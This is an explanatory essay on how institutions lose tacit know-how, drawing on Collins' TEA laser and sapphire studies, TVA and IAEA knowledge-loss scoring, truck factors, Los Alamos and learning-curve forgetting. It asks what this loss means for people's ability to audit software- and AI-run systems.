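# Lost institutional know-how and the human ability to audit machine-run systems

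## What know-how is, and what auditing a machine-run system requires

Know-how is the ability to do a technical task, as distinct from having a description of it. An institution can keep every drawing of a machine it once built routinely and still lose the ability to build it. This loss is called organisational forgetting, and it happens over the years as people leave, a production line stands idle, or someone scraps the tools or mislays the records. The American nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make a material called Fogbank for this reason, and engineers who went back to the F-1, the engine of the Saturn V moon rocket, had a similar difficulty.

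In a machine-run system, software (including AI) makes the routine decisions or does the maintenance while people supervise. Supervising is a technical task too, so it takes know-how, which can be lost. Whoever is responsible for such a system needs to know whether the people around it could still explain, repair or stop it, and even extensive documentation doesn't establish that.

### Knowing more than one can tell

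Discussions of know-how usually start with a remark by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), gives the argument in more detail. It observes that a cyclist knows how to stay upright without being able to say how, and may even keep cycling while holding a wrong theory of it.

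The explanation is that people can know a thing in two ways, by attending to it or by relying on it while they attend to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat instead, he misses the ball. People often cannot report what they know only by relying on it, and if they turn their whole attention to it, their performance fails.

People do study and teach skills, but both methods seem to leave part of the skill for the learner to discover. Polanyi grants that a motion study can pick out some of the muscular acts in a skill, but a learner who has mastered each act must still discover how to put them together. A pupil must likewise make an intelligent effort to carry out a teacher's instructions, and in doing so discovers what the teacher was unable to say. If this is right, a written procedure is complete only for a reader who already has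 some of the skill. That is awkward for an institution that writes its procedures down because its skilled people are about to leave.

Know-how includes more than manual skill. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but in Polanyi's view the knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. Recognising a face works the same way. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when he was shown photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. Supervising a machine is probably more like diagnosis than like cycling.

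Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that its holders have not put into words, or cannot. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, likewise counts as tacit the things that pass between scientists by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Writing can save only the knowledge that can be put into words, and people trying to save a skill often cannot tell in advance which parts of it can be.

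### The TEA laser

The classic evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how a new gas laser, the "transversely excited atmospheric" or TEA laser, spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. The Canadians first ran the laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It was small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. About thirteen papers a quarter were citing the original article.

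Even so, nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, some using preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers in the study involved people moving temporarily. The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Twice, respondents described failing to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

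In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained what the paper versions lacked. The laser needs a large capacitor wired to its top electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it opposes rapid changes in current, so the laser would not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

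Part of knowing how to build the laser was also knowing which parts of the specification did not matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory could not manage the machining, and Collins estimated that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 on the attempt. Another had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

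This evidence establishes less than people sometimes take from it. The laboratories were competing, and some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything, so part of the missing knowledge was withheld. Many of the early articles did little more than claim priority. In 2021 Collins remembered the information in the journals as very good, though the 1974 verdict on the early papers was much harsher. Collins also allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and acknowledged that a new experimental field was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. A much fuller article eventually appeared, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. The first thing one American laboratory did with it was telephone its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. An institution whose makers have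 died can still read the article, but has nobody to ask about it.

A later case shows that know-how can pass slowly even between groups who meet in person and are willing to share it. Physicists wanted to measure how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing once set vibrating, which they express as a number called Q. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, but for about twenty years nobody outside Moscow got above roughly 50 million. As Collins recounts, a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. They finally got one in June 1999, after the physicist had returned to Glasgow for another week of long days at the apparatus. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present.

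Collins distinguishes five things that such visits can pass on:

- tricks that the expert has kept back, or that a journal had no space for
- details that neither side mentions, because each is concentrating on different variables
- things that a person has to point at, demonstrate or let the other feel
- habits that the visitor picks up without either party noticing that they matter
- abilities that people exercise without knowing how, as they do in speaking their own language

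A longer, more candid article would deal with the first. The others require people to work side by side, at least until someone understands the procedure well enough to explain it explicitly.

### What carries know-how

Know-how exists in records, tools, materials, suppliers and habits of work as well as in people. All of these appear in the laser and sapphire stories.

Know-how resides first in people, though perhaps collectively rather than individually. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reports the view that an important form of tacit knowledge, including the craft knowledge of laboratories, belongs to a society and that individuals draw on it. If so, an institution that interviews its retiring experts one at a time may miss what they could do only together.

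Records can correct a faulty memory. The Moscow physicist had left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow, where the team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it and never got a high reading. He then checked the laboratory notebooks in Moscow and found that the crystal was worse than he had said. The episode also shows why materials belong on the list. For years Western physicists could not be sure whether the Russians had a better technique or just better crystals, and they became less doubtful only when a crystal grown in America gave a similar result.

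Tools and suppliers are easier to overlook, because people who make drawings assume they will be available. The detailed laser article had to include instructions for making a tool as well as the laser. A list of manufacturers' part numbers helps only while the manufacturers still make the parts. The American laboratory that followed the article decided to contract out the machining of its electrodes, which meant that another firm would then hold some of its know-how.

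Habits are the hardest to list. If an experimenter does something without realising that it matters, no inventory will include it, and a reorganisation can end the practice without anyone recording a change.

Tacit knowledge can also stop being necessary. Collins describes how a difficult procedure becomes routine once someone packages it in "turnkey" equipment that a person without the skill can use. Automation does this on a large scale, with real benefits. But it also shifts the know-how from the users to the equipment's makers, and the users may not notice the loss for years.

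### Understanding, repairing and overseeing

People who depend on a machine-run system may lose the ability to understand, repair or oversee it, and these three abilities are easy to confuse. Understanding the system means being able to explain how it produces its results and predict what a change would do. Repairing it means getting it working again after a failure. Overseeing it means remaining able to see what it is doing and to correct or stop it.

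Most drivers have the last of these without the other two. They watch the road and the gauges, brake when they should, and pull over when the temperature light comes on, but they couldn't explain how the engine works or repair it. This works well enough because garages can do the repairs and the warning light works. If the light fails, a driver who has never learned what an overheating engine smells like will probably keep going. This kind of oversight depends on instruments that other people design and maintain.

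There are other ways to have one of these abilities without another. A developer of the second version of the TEA laser told Collins of having four mutually contradictory theories about how it worked, yet the laser did work. A team's success in keeping a system running is therefore weak evidence that anyone on the team understands it, and an institution that wants to know whether it has all three abilities has to look for each separately.

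### What an audit has to establish

An audit is an examination, by someone other than a system's builder or operator, of whether the system does what it should. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports a recent example in which New York audited its utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency". How much an auditor has to understand depends on whether people can check the system's result without knowing how the system produced it.

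A visitor with no idea how the TEA laser worked could still confirm that it did, because its beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins, who was also studying the early gravitational-wave detectors, told Physics Today that no such test existed for them. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should register anything at all, so the output could not show whether the machine was sound, and they had to argue about the apparatus and the statistics. A machine-run system may resemble either. Software that sorts a list is like the laser because its output is easy to check, while software that decides how much reserve power to hold against a storm that may never arrive is closer to the detector, since an uneventful winter shows very little about whether the decision was good.

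Checking a result takes some understanding even in the easier case, because an auditor who does not know how a system tends to fail cannot know which of its results to distrust. One scientist told Collins that laboratories' big lasers worked unpredictably, perhaps one day in five, so a demonstration on a good day would have misled an inspector who did not know this. In the sapphire experiments, nearly every mistake drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading, so a high reading is hard to get by accident, although Collins notes that it would be very easy to fake.

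The know-how an auditor needs comes largely from contact with people who have built such systems, but that contact also breeds trust. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were correct because of the care and evident honesty they saw there, although they had not seen a single high reading. They turned out to be right, but the purpose of bringing in an outsider is to avoid relying on that kind of confidence.

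AI now builds and runs enough to make this a pressing matter. As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in 2024 to 75% in April 2026, and engineers now supervise teams of autonomous agents, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). AI's role in running physical systems also appears to be growing, though the evidence is less exact. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky judged in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning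 of American critical infrastructure, and that adoption was outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

In software, the difference between checking a result and understanding it has become a practical problem. Anthropic considers code good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and build on it. It reports that Claude improved at writing code that works sooner than at writing code others can understand and build on, though many staff now rate it about as good as human programmers at the latter. But reading the code still takes people time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents made coding more productive but lengthened reviews, and that more of the changes needed revision. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, only 26% were very confident that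 they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). When a team understands less than its work requires, the shortfall is called cognitive debt.

In the same survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. Agents reviewing their own code is not an audit, though automated review does catch faults. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Kerner also reports that only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. At most of the others, an outside auditor would have little to measure the code against.

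## Finding and recording know-how before it is lost

Much of an institution's know-how leaves with people who retire, and the institution can usually find out in advance when they will go. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a publicly owned American power company, began doing this systematically in about 2000. It had cut its staff from 53,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,400 in 2006 and had hired very few beginners, according to Kosilov's *Case Study on Knowledge Loss Risk Assessment* (2011). About 35% of its nuclear staff had retired within six years, and another 35% would soon be eligible, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006). Many of them had built the plants they ran. TVA's *Knowledge Retention* adds that as the company shrank, it lost the understudies who would once have learned from them.

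TVA developed a method for scoring the know-how it was about to lose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the method in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) and updated it in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017). It is still in use. The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) of Eskom, the South African power company, has a risk matrix with the same two factors.

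### Scoring what will go

The attrition factor records how soon a person will leave. TVA uses a voluntary questionnaire that asks employees when they plan to retire, and about 80% fill it in. This presumably works only while they trust the company not to use their answers against them. The person's manager assigns the position factor, which records how critical the person's knowledge is and how hard it would be to replace. The IAEA's 2017 scales are as follows.

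| Factor | When the person will leave | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; takes 3–5 years to learn; no ready replacement |
| 4 | Within the third calendar year from now | Critical, with some documentation or a few people elsewhere who know it; 2–4 years |
| 3 | Within the fourth | Important, but documentation exists or others on site know it; 1–2 years |
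| 2 | Within the fifth | Procedural or less critical, with good procedures and training; under a year |
| 1 | Within the sixth or later | Common; outside recruits are easy to find |

Multiplying the two factors gives a total between 1 and 25. At 20 or above, the IAEA calls for immediate action, including a dated plan for retaining what the person knows. It calls for a staffing plan at 16 to 19, and for some thought about how to fill the position at 10 to 15. Below 10, managers need only note the position's duties and decide whether they will need a replacement.

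Here is how this works for three invented employees at an invented power station.

| Invented employee | Attrition | Position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth maintains the protective relays and retires this year. An engineer at another plant knows part of her job. | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Omar, the best shift supervisor, also retires this year. Good procedures exist, and two colleagues know the work. | 5 | 3 | 15 |
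| Lena, aged 34, is the only person who understands the program that controls the standby pumps. She has no plans to leave. | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Ruth comes first, and the station should have a successor working beside her now. Omar's manager might well have given him a position factor of 5, for a total of 25, which would have put him above Ruth. The IAEA warns that managers tend to rate strong performers as having unique knowledge, and asks the whole management team to review the scores together. This happened at TVA, where plant managers worried about losing a systems engineer, "Ron", until they found that two or three other engineers knew each of his systems nearly as well.

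Lena comes last, although the station would be in serious trouble if she resigned tomorrow. The IAEA therefore adds a rule that anyone with a position factor of 5 should have a retention plan, whatever the total. In TVA's results for 2007, which Kosilov reproduces, only 12 of 11,816 positions had a total of 20 or more, but 48 had a position factor of 5. Of those 48, 30 had a total of just 5, because nobody expected their holders to leave for years. Multiplying the factors works well for retirements, which can be foreseen, but poorly for resignations, illness and accidents.

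Scoring people one at a time also cannot reveal a skill that nobody on the staff has any more. The 2017 guidance therefore starts a step earlier, with managers listing the competences each unit needs and counting the people who have them. In its example, a unit that runs a training simulator needs three people who know instrumentation and control, and has none. (The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, applies scoring to old computer systems rather than to people.)

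Someone then interviews the person chosen from the ranking. Some questions are broad, such as what the employee would tell a replacement given only one day. Others produce lists of equipment, contacts and the locations of drawings and spare parts. The most valuable questions are probably about patterns, such as which sounds or readings seem to indicate a fault but are routine. Managers then shorten the list of know-how by asking how important each item is, how soon it will be lost, how hard it would be to pass on, and what it would cost to recover later.

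The next step depends on the kind of know-how at risk. At the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), "Donna" was the expert on several annual reports. She had kept detailed files and checklists, so she only had to hand them over and explain them. If only one person can repair a very old piece of equipment, TVA suggests that it may make more sense to replace the equipment than the person.

Other know-how takes longer to hand over. The IAEA has published a sample plan for an engineer at TVA's Sequoyah nuclear plant who analyses piping with software that no other plant uses. By the plan's estimate, a graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan therefore calls for the engineer to compile a reference library and help train a successor, who carries out a trial task under the engineer's direction.

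### The truck factor

Software teams can look for the same danger without interviewing anyone. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave no one who understands it. The term comes from a joke about those people being hit by a truck. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a mock announcement of the death of Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python. People at a meeting had objected to using Python because it depended so heavily on him.

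Avelino, Passos and colleagues tell this story in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), which estimates the number from a project's repository, the store that holds its code and a history of who changed what. The method has four main steps:

1. List the project's own source files, leaving out code from elsewhere, and merge the different names and email addresses that one developer may have used.
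2. Score each developer's authorship of each file as 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC). FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made, and AC is the number that everyone else made.
3. Count a developer as an author of the file if the score is at least 3.293 and is more than 75% of the highest score for that file.
4. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, and keep going until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

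Creating a file counts for about as much as making seven changes to it. Suppose one developer creates a file and changes it once, and another then changes it ten times. The creator scores 3.79 and the newcomer 4.71, so both count as authors, even if the creator stopped working on the file long ago. Developers from six projects complained to Avelino and colleagues about this kind of error. A later variant also factors in how recently each developer worked on the file, and *Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes it as more accurate.

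Avelino and colleagues applied their method to 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found that 34% had a truck factor of one and another 31% had a truck factor of two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57. The results depend heavily on which files the researchers count. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 until they left out the thousands of installation recipes that outsiders had contributed, which lowered it to 2.

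The researchers also asked the projects' developers whether the results were right. Among projects whose developers gave a clear answer, 84% agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers, but only 53% agreed that losing them would mean trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over. Three of the projects had already lost their only key developer. One was almost inactive, but the other two had carried on. A developer from one of those two credited its thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. A low truck factor is a reason to look more closely at a project, but it is a poor guide to how well the project would recover.

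The method also assumes that people understand the code they wrote, which is less safe to assume as AI writes more of it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025), Cury and Avelino took 24 prominent projects and subtracted a share of the lines that developers had added to some files, as though ChatGPT had written them. This measurably changed the results in most of the scenarios they tested. The study suggests that the method's estimates are fragile, but it doesn't measure what developers understand, because Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from code they paste in.

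*The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that the truck factor of an AI-generated codebase accurately measures who authored the code but no longer who understands it, and offers no replacement measure. Reviewers cannot fill this gap by asking the author because, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, no colleague remains to answer questions about a change after an AI agent's session ends. A team that relies on the repository alone may believe that five people understand a program when all five only approved it.

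### Ways of recording know-how

Finding the right person is easier than recording what they know. An exit interview is an inexpensive way to do this, and it works well for facts, such as whom to telephone about a part or what went wrong in a past breakdown. It works less well for things the person does without thinking. The IAEA warns that a step may be so ingrained that the expert doesn't recognise it as critical. To reduce this risk, its interview guide includes several questions that cover the same information. But the IAEA also wants people to leave out skills that are standard for their job. They are supposed to include anything they are unsure about, but that is little help with something they have never thought about. The process for making Fogbank depended on a detail that its makers never recorded because they did not know it mattered, and it is hard to see what question would have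 revealed it.

Some experts also choose not to share what they know. The IAEA lists several reasons, including fear of losing their status or job. It recommends debriefing people straight after a task, while they still remember the details, but this doesn't make reluctant experts more willing to share.

Film can preserve details that an expert would never think to mention. "Byron", a foreman at TVA, could judge how corroded the inside of a pipe was by tapping it in a certain spot with a certain wrench and listening. TVA filmed him doing several tests. A viewer can see how he holds the wrench, if the camera caught it, but cannot tell whether the grip matters or ask about a sound that isn't on the film. A film of a working TEA laser would have shown where the capacitor went, but not that its position mattered. TVA also asked Byron to coach several other employees.

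Archives have an advantage over interviews and film because people wrote the records at the time rather than recalling events decades later. They may contain a measurement that seemed unimportant then and turns out to be essential. But people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows, so even an enormous archive can lack what a newcomer needs.

Apprenticeship, in which a learner works beside an expert, can pass on the tacit knowledge that the other methods miss. But it leaves no written record, so if the learner resigns, the institution loses what the learner gained. The IAEA makes a similar point about mentoring and suggests combining it with a second method that leaves a record. Apprenticeship also requires employing the expert and the learner at the same time, which a company can't do if it fills a post only after its holder has left.

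### How Los Alamos preserves what it knows

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, uses all of these methods. It has good reason to, since more than half its staff have worked there for less than five years. Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests, recalls in an issue of the laboratory's magazine devoted to knowledge that in the testing years knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). People were busy and did not record it, and some of it was lost when the United States stopped full-scale testing.

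A team at the laboratory now films experienced employees, many of them close to retirement, explaining how they work and why they made particular decisions. It has made more than 100 recordings in eight years. The laboratory's archive holds tens of millions of items, including detailed production records from Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado. Jason Kritter, who heads the division responsible for the archive, says these records help today's staff make better-informed decisions.

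A collection of that size is hard to search, so the laboratory has built an AI tool called Terrier, which lets staff with the right clearances search more than two million documents. Its developers began by interviewing experts and mapping how the main concepts were connected. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, and experts can review the results. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the project, says that human cataloguers would do this better but would need about 2,000 years. Terrier returns results from the documents themselves, so users can check them, but it cannot retrieve knowledge that was never written down.

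The laboratory also puts much effort into teaching. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist there, says it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design. One course lasts three years and takes 10 to 15 students, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. About 4,000 employees have attended a much shorter orientation since 2019.

Training for work in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves, is more like an apprenticeship. Each instructor teaches three people at a time in a mock-up with nothing radioactive in it, then evaluates them one by one. Those who qualify then learn specific processes from mentors, and must requalify every two years.

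Most of the achievements the magazine reports are quantities, such as the number of recordings or the estimated 55 hours of searching that organised materials save each new member of one design team. These are useful, but they do not show that a newcomer can do what the retired expert did. The glovebox evaluation comes closer, because an instructor watches each trainee do the work.

Some of the laboratory's scientists have also studied the records of its early fusion research and written 35 papers about that research, Spivey reports in *An academic approach* (2026). This is some evidence that people who were not there can still understand the old documents, though writing a history is easier than repeating the work.

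### Records that no newcomer has worked from

A written procedure can be incomplete for years without anyone noticing, because the people who know the job don't need to follow it. The gap becomes apparent when a newcomer first tries to work from the document alone, and by then the expert may have left.

The usual measures of success will not reveal unusable instructions in time. The IAEA suggests counting interviews, experience reports and visits to the database, and rating the reports' quality from 1 to 5. It lists completing more than 80% of the retention plans as a possible criterion of success. An institution could meet all of these targets with instructions that nobody could follow. TVA also looks at whether performance stays steady as people leave, which is closer to what matters. But a procedure needed once in ten years could be useless without affecting performance until someone needed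 it.

The trial task in the Sequoyah plan is a better check. The successor does the work while the engineer is still there, and each question the successor has to ask shows something missing from the reference library. Until a newcomer has worked from an institution's records, its staff do not know what the records leave out, however many there are.

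## Deciding whether to keep a capability in use or let it lapse

The surest way to keep know-how is to keep using it, but practice costs money, and sometimes nobody needs what it produces. A shipyard may have no orders for the submarine it knows how to build, or software may now do a job that engineers used to do by hand. The institution must then either pay for practice it does not need now or let the ability lapse and accept the cost of rebuilding it later. Economists have tried to measure how fast such abilities fade, mostly by studying the hours of labour needed to build each ship or aircraft.

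### Learning curves and forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft took less labour, material and overhead to build as a factory built more of them. Engineers took from this a rule of thumb called the 20% learning curve, in which each doubling of the number already built cuts the inputs for the next one by 20%. If the tenth aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the twentieth takes 80,000 and the fortieth 64,000. As a formula, this is

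L = A × K^θ

where L is the labour needed for the next aircraft, A is a constant, K is the factory's experience and θ is a negative number that sets how steep the curve is. For a 20% curve θ is about −0.32, because 2 to the power −0.32 is about 0.8.

In Wright's version, K is simply the number of aircraft built so far, so one finished thirty years ago counts for as much as one finished last month. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, finds this hard to believe of Boeing's 747, since few of the people who built it in the early 1970s were likely to be still at the company two decades later. To allow for such losses, economists let the stock of experience shrink a little each month:

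K(t) = d × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock in month t, d is the share of it the factory retains from one month to the next, and q is the number of units the factory makes. If d is 1, the factory forgets nothing and the model reduces to Wright's curve. If d is less than 1, recent work counts for more than old work.

A factory working at a steady rate eventually stops improving, because it loses as much experience each month as it gains. Its stock of experience levels off at q/(1−d), where q is monthly output and d is the share of experience retained each month. A factory that makes one aircraft a month and retains 96% of its experience levels off at 25 aircraft's worth, even if it has built hundreds. If it then permanently halves its output, the stock gradually falls by half, and on a 20% learning curve each aircraft ends up costing 25% more.

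The stock K is a modelling convenience that nobody can observe directly. In Benkard's account, its decline represents several things, including staff turnover, layoffs, routines that people no longer practise, and ordinary forgetting. A factory can therefore lose experience even if no worker forgets anything.

### Liberty ships and the L-1011

During the Second World War, American shipyards mass-produced cheap cargo vessels called Liberty ships. Researchers often use these yards to study learning because they opened at different times and their productivity rose by about 40% a year. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple fitted a learning curve that allowed for forgetting to the yards' records and concluded that experience was lost very quickly. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a figure of between 15% and 25% a month from César Hidalgo, who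 studies how economies gain and lose knowledge. Argote and colleagues also found that yards which opened later started out more productive, but that yards already operating gained little from one another's experience.

Benkard found a much slower loss of know-how in the production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars. It supplied Benkard with the direct labour hours for almost every aircraft. The hours per aircraft fell much as Wright would have expected until the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first, and then they rose. Airlines' orders were erratic in those years, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The hours reached a second peak at the 181st aircraft, finished in March 1980, when the company was building quickly again.

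An ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 aircraft well but the whole run badly. When Benkard allowed experience to decay, more than three-quarters of the remaining error disappeared. Benkard's preferred estimate was that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. Other explanations for the rise, including a strike in late 1977, the price of materials and the difficulty of speeding up production, did not work as well.

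Lockheed's contract with its machinists' union may be part of the reason. When a job opened up, existing employees had the right to move into it. Their old jobs then had to be filled the same way, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Layoffs caused a similar chain of moves down into other jobs. When orders recovered, the company often could not rehire the workers it had laid off. Aircraft production is also so slow that workers do some tasks only rarely and have time to forget them.

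The other change in those years was a new model, the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage. Lockheed began building it in 1978 on the same line as the older versions. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of the experience gained on one version carried over to the other, so the first -500 needed roughly 25% more labour than a standard aircraft would have. That carryover is surprisingly low for two versions of one airliner built in the same plants, and it suggests that an institution cannot count on similar work to maintain a skill.

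It also shows how easily a study can overestimate forgetting. When Benkard ignored the difference between the models, the estimated share of experience retained each month fell from 96.0% to 95.2%, because some of the extra work of switching looked like lost experience. Something similar seems to have happened with the ships. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to allow for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switched to a more complicated kind of ship would need more hours per ship even if it had forgotten nothing. Thompson's rates of forgetting were much lower than the earlier ones, and "may well be zero". Hidalgo, in the Financial Times' *How economies forget*, puts them at 3% to 6% a month.

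Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski challenged Benkard's result too, arguing that earlier studies had left out the ordinary troubles of a production line. Two of them had worked in the 1980s as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which built the L-1011's main rival. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports that they modelled the costs of another McDonnell Douglas airliner, the MD-80, using parts shortages, strikes, and airlines' demands for spare parts pulled from unfinished aircraft. These factors explained the rise in costs when output picked up, so the model did not need to include forgetting. On the L-1011 they still found some forgetting, but much less than Benkard had. This part of their case is weaker because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute.

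At both companies, costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept working on the line in place of the usual workers. This is good evidence that an institution can survive a short interruption if people who know the work stay. But strikers come back when the strike ends, so we can infer little from it about a shipyard that has dismissed its workforce for ten years.

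When maintaining a capability, the cause of its loss matters as much as the rate, because the remedy for missing parts is to store parts, while the remedy for departures is to keep people or train replacements. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) examined two causes in ambulance companies and found that staff turnover had about twice the effect of the decay of individual skills. Ambulance crews work very differently from aircraft builders, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, but it gives some reason to worry about departures first.

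### What a year's stop would cost

Suppose a factory on a 20% learning curve makes nothing for twelve months. The share of its experience that remains is d¹², where d is the share retained each month, and the cost of the first unit after the stop follows from the learning curve. The table gives the results for the rates these studies found.

| Retained each month | Left after a year | Extra cost of the first unit | Whose estimate |
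|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | none | Thompson, if the loss is zero |
| 97% | 69% | 12% | Thompson, lower loss in Hidalgo's range |
| 96% | 61% | 17% | Benkard |
| 94% | 48% | 27% | Thompson, higher loss in Hidalgo's range |
| 85% | 14% | 87% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, lower loss |
| 75% | 3% | 204% | Argote, Beckman and Epple, higher loss |

The first and last rows both come from studies of the same wartime shipyards, yet a manager would pay nothing to avoid the stop based on the first estimate and a good deal based on the last. The cost of a stop also depends on how steep the learning curve is. Labor hours for the L-1011 fell by about 36% with each doubling of experience. At that rate, a year's stop with 96% of experience retained each month would raise the hours needed for the first aircraft afterward by more than a third.

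The first unit accounts for only part of the extra labour, though. A factory that loses experience quickly also recovers quickly, because its experience never amounted to more than the last few months' work. Suppose the factory had been making one unit a month for years and returns to that rate after the stop. If it retains 75% of its experience each month, the first unit takes about three times the usual labour, but the sixth takes only 9% extra. If it retains 96%, the first takes 17% extra, but the twelfth still takes nearly 10% extra. Over the following years, the extra labour adds up to about three and a half units' worth in both cases.

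The rate of forgetting therefore matters most to an institution whose first attempt has to succeed. A manufacturer with a long order book can spread the cost of a bad start over hundreds of units, but an operator who has to take over from a failed control system can't make several poor attempts first.

An institution that has never stopped using a capability will find it very hard to work out how fast it would forget it. Forgetting is visible in the L-1011 figures only because output varied so widely. Benkard points out that if production is steady, a factory that learns at 20% and forgets nothing looks much like one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. Even when output is uneven, an analyst needs records of the labour that went into each unit and of every product change, strike and shortage that might have raised it.

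The formula also becomes less believable as the stop gets longer. Benkard fitted it to a production line that never built fewer than four aircraft in a year, so even a twelve-month stop is outside the data. After a five-year stop, the formula predicts that the first unit will take 2.2 times as much labor if the factory retains 96% of its experience each month, which is plausible, but about 260 times as much if it retains 75%, which is absurd. The formula also predicts only how much longer work will take, so it can't represent a team that is unable to do the work at all because it lacks one essential detail, as happened with Fogbank.

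### Restarts after a gap

Britain's Astute submarines are the usual example of an expensive restart. Britain had designed its previous class, the Vanguard missile submarines, in the 1980s, and did not order the first three Astutes until 1997. By then the yard at Barrow-in-Furness had lost much of its workforce, including experienced designers. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years late. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a RAND study by John Schank and colleagues, gives the long gap as one of the main causes.

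The gap had affected the customer as well as the builder. The Ministry of Defence had cut its technical staff and passed much of the responsibility for the design to the contractor, so it had fewer people who could judge whether the work was going well. Barrow recovered partly with help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing and building submarines. This is consistent with the history of the TEA laser, which laboratories managed to build after contact with someone who had already built one. But the yard was also using new design software and working under a new owner and a new kind of contract, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from lost know-how.

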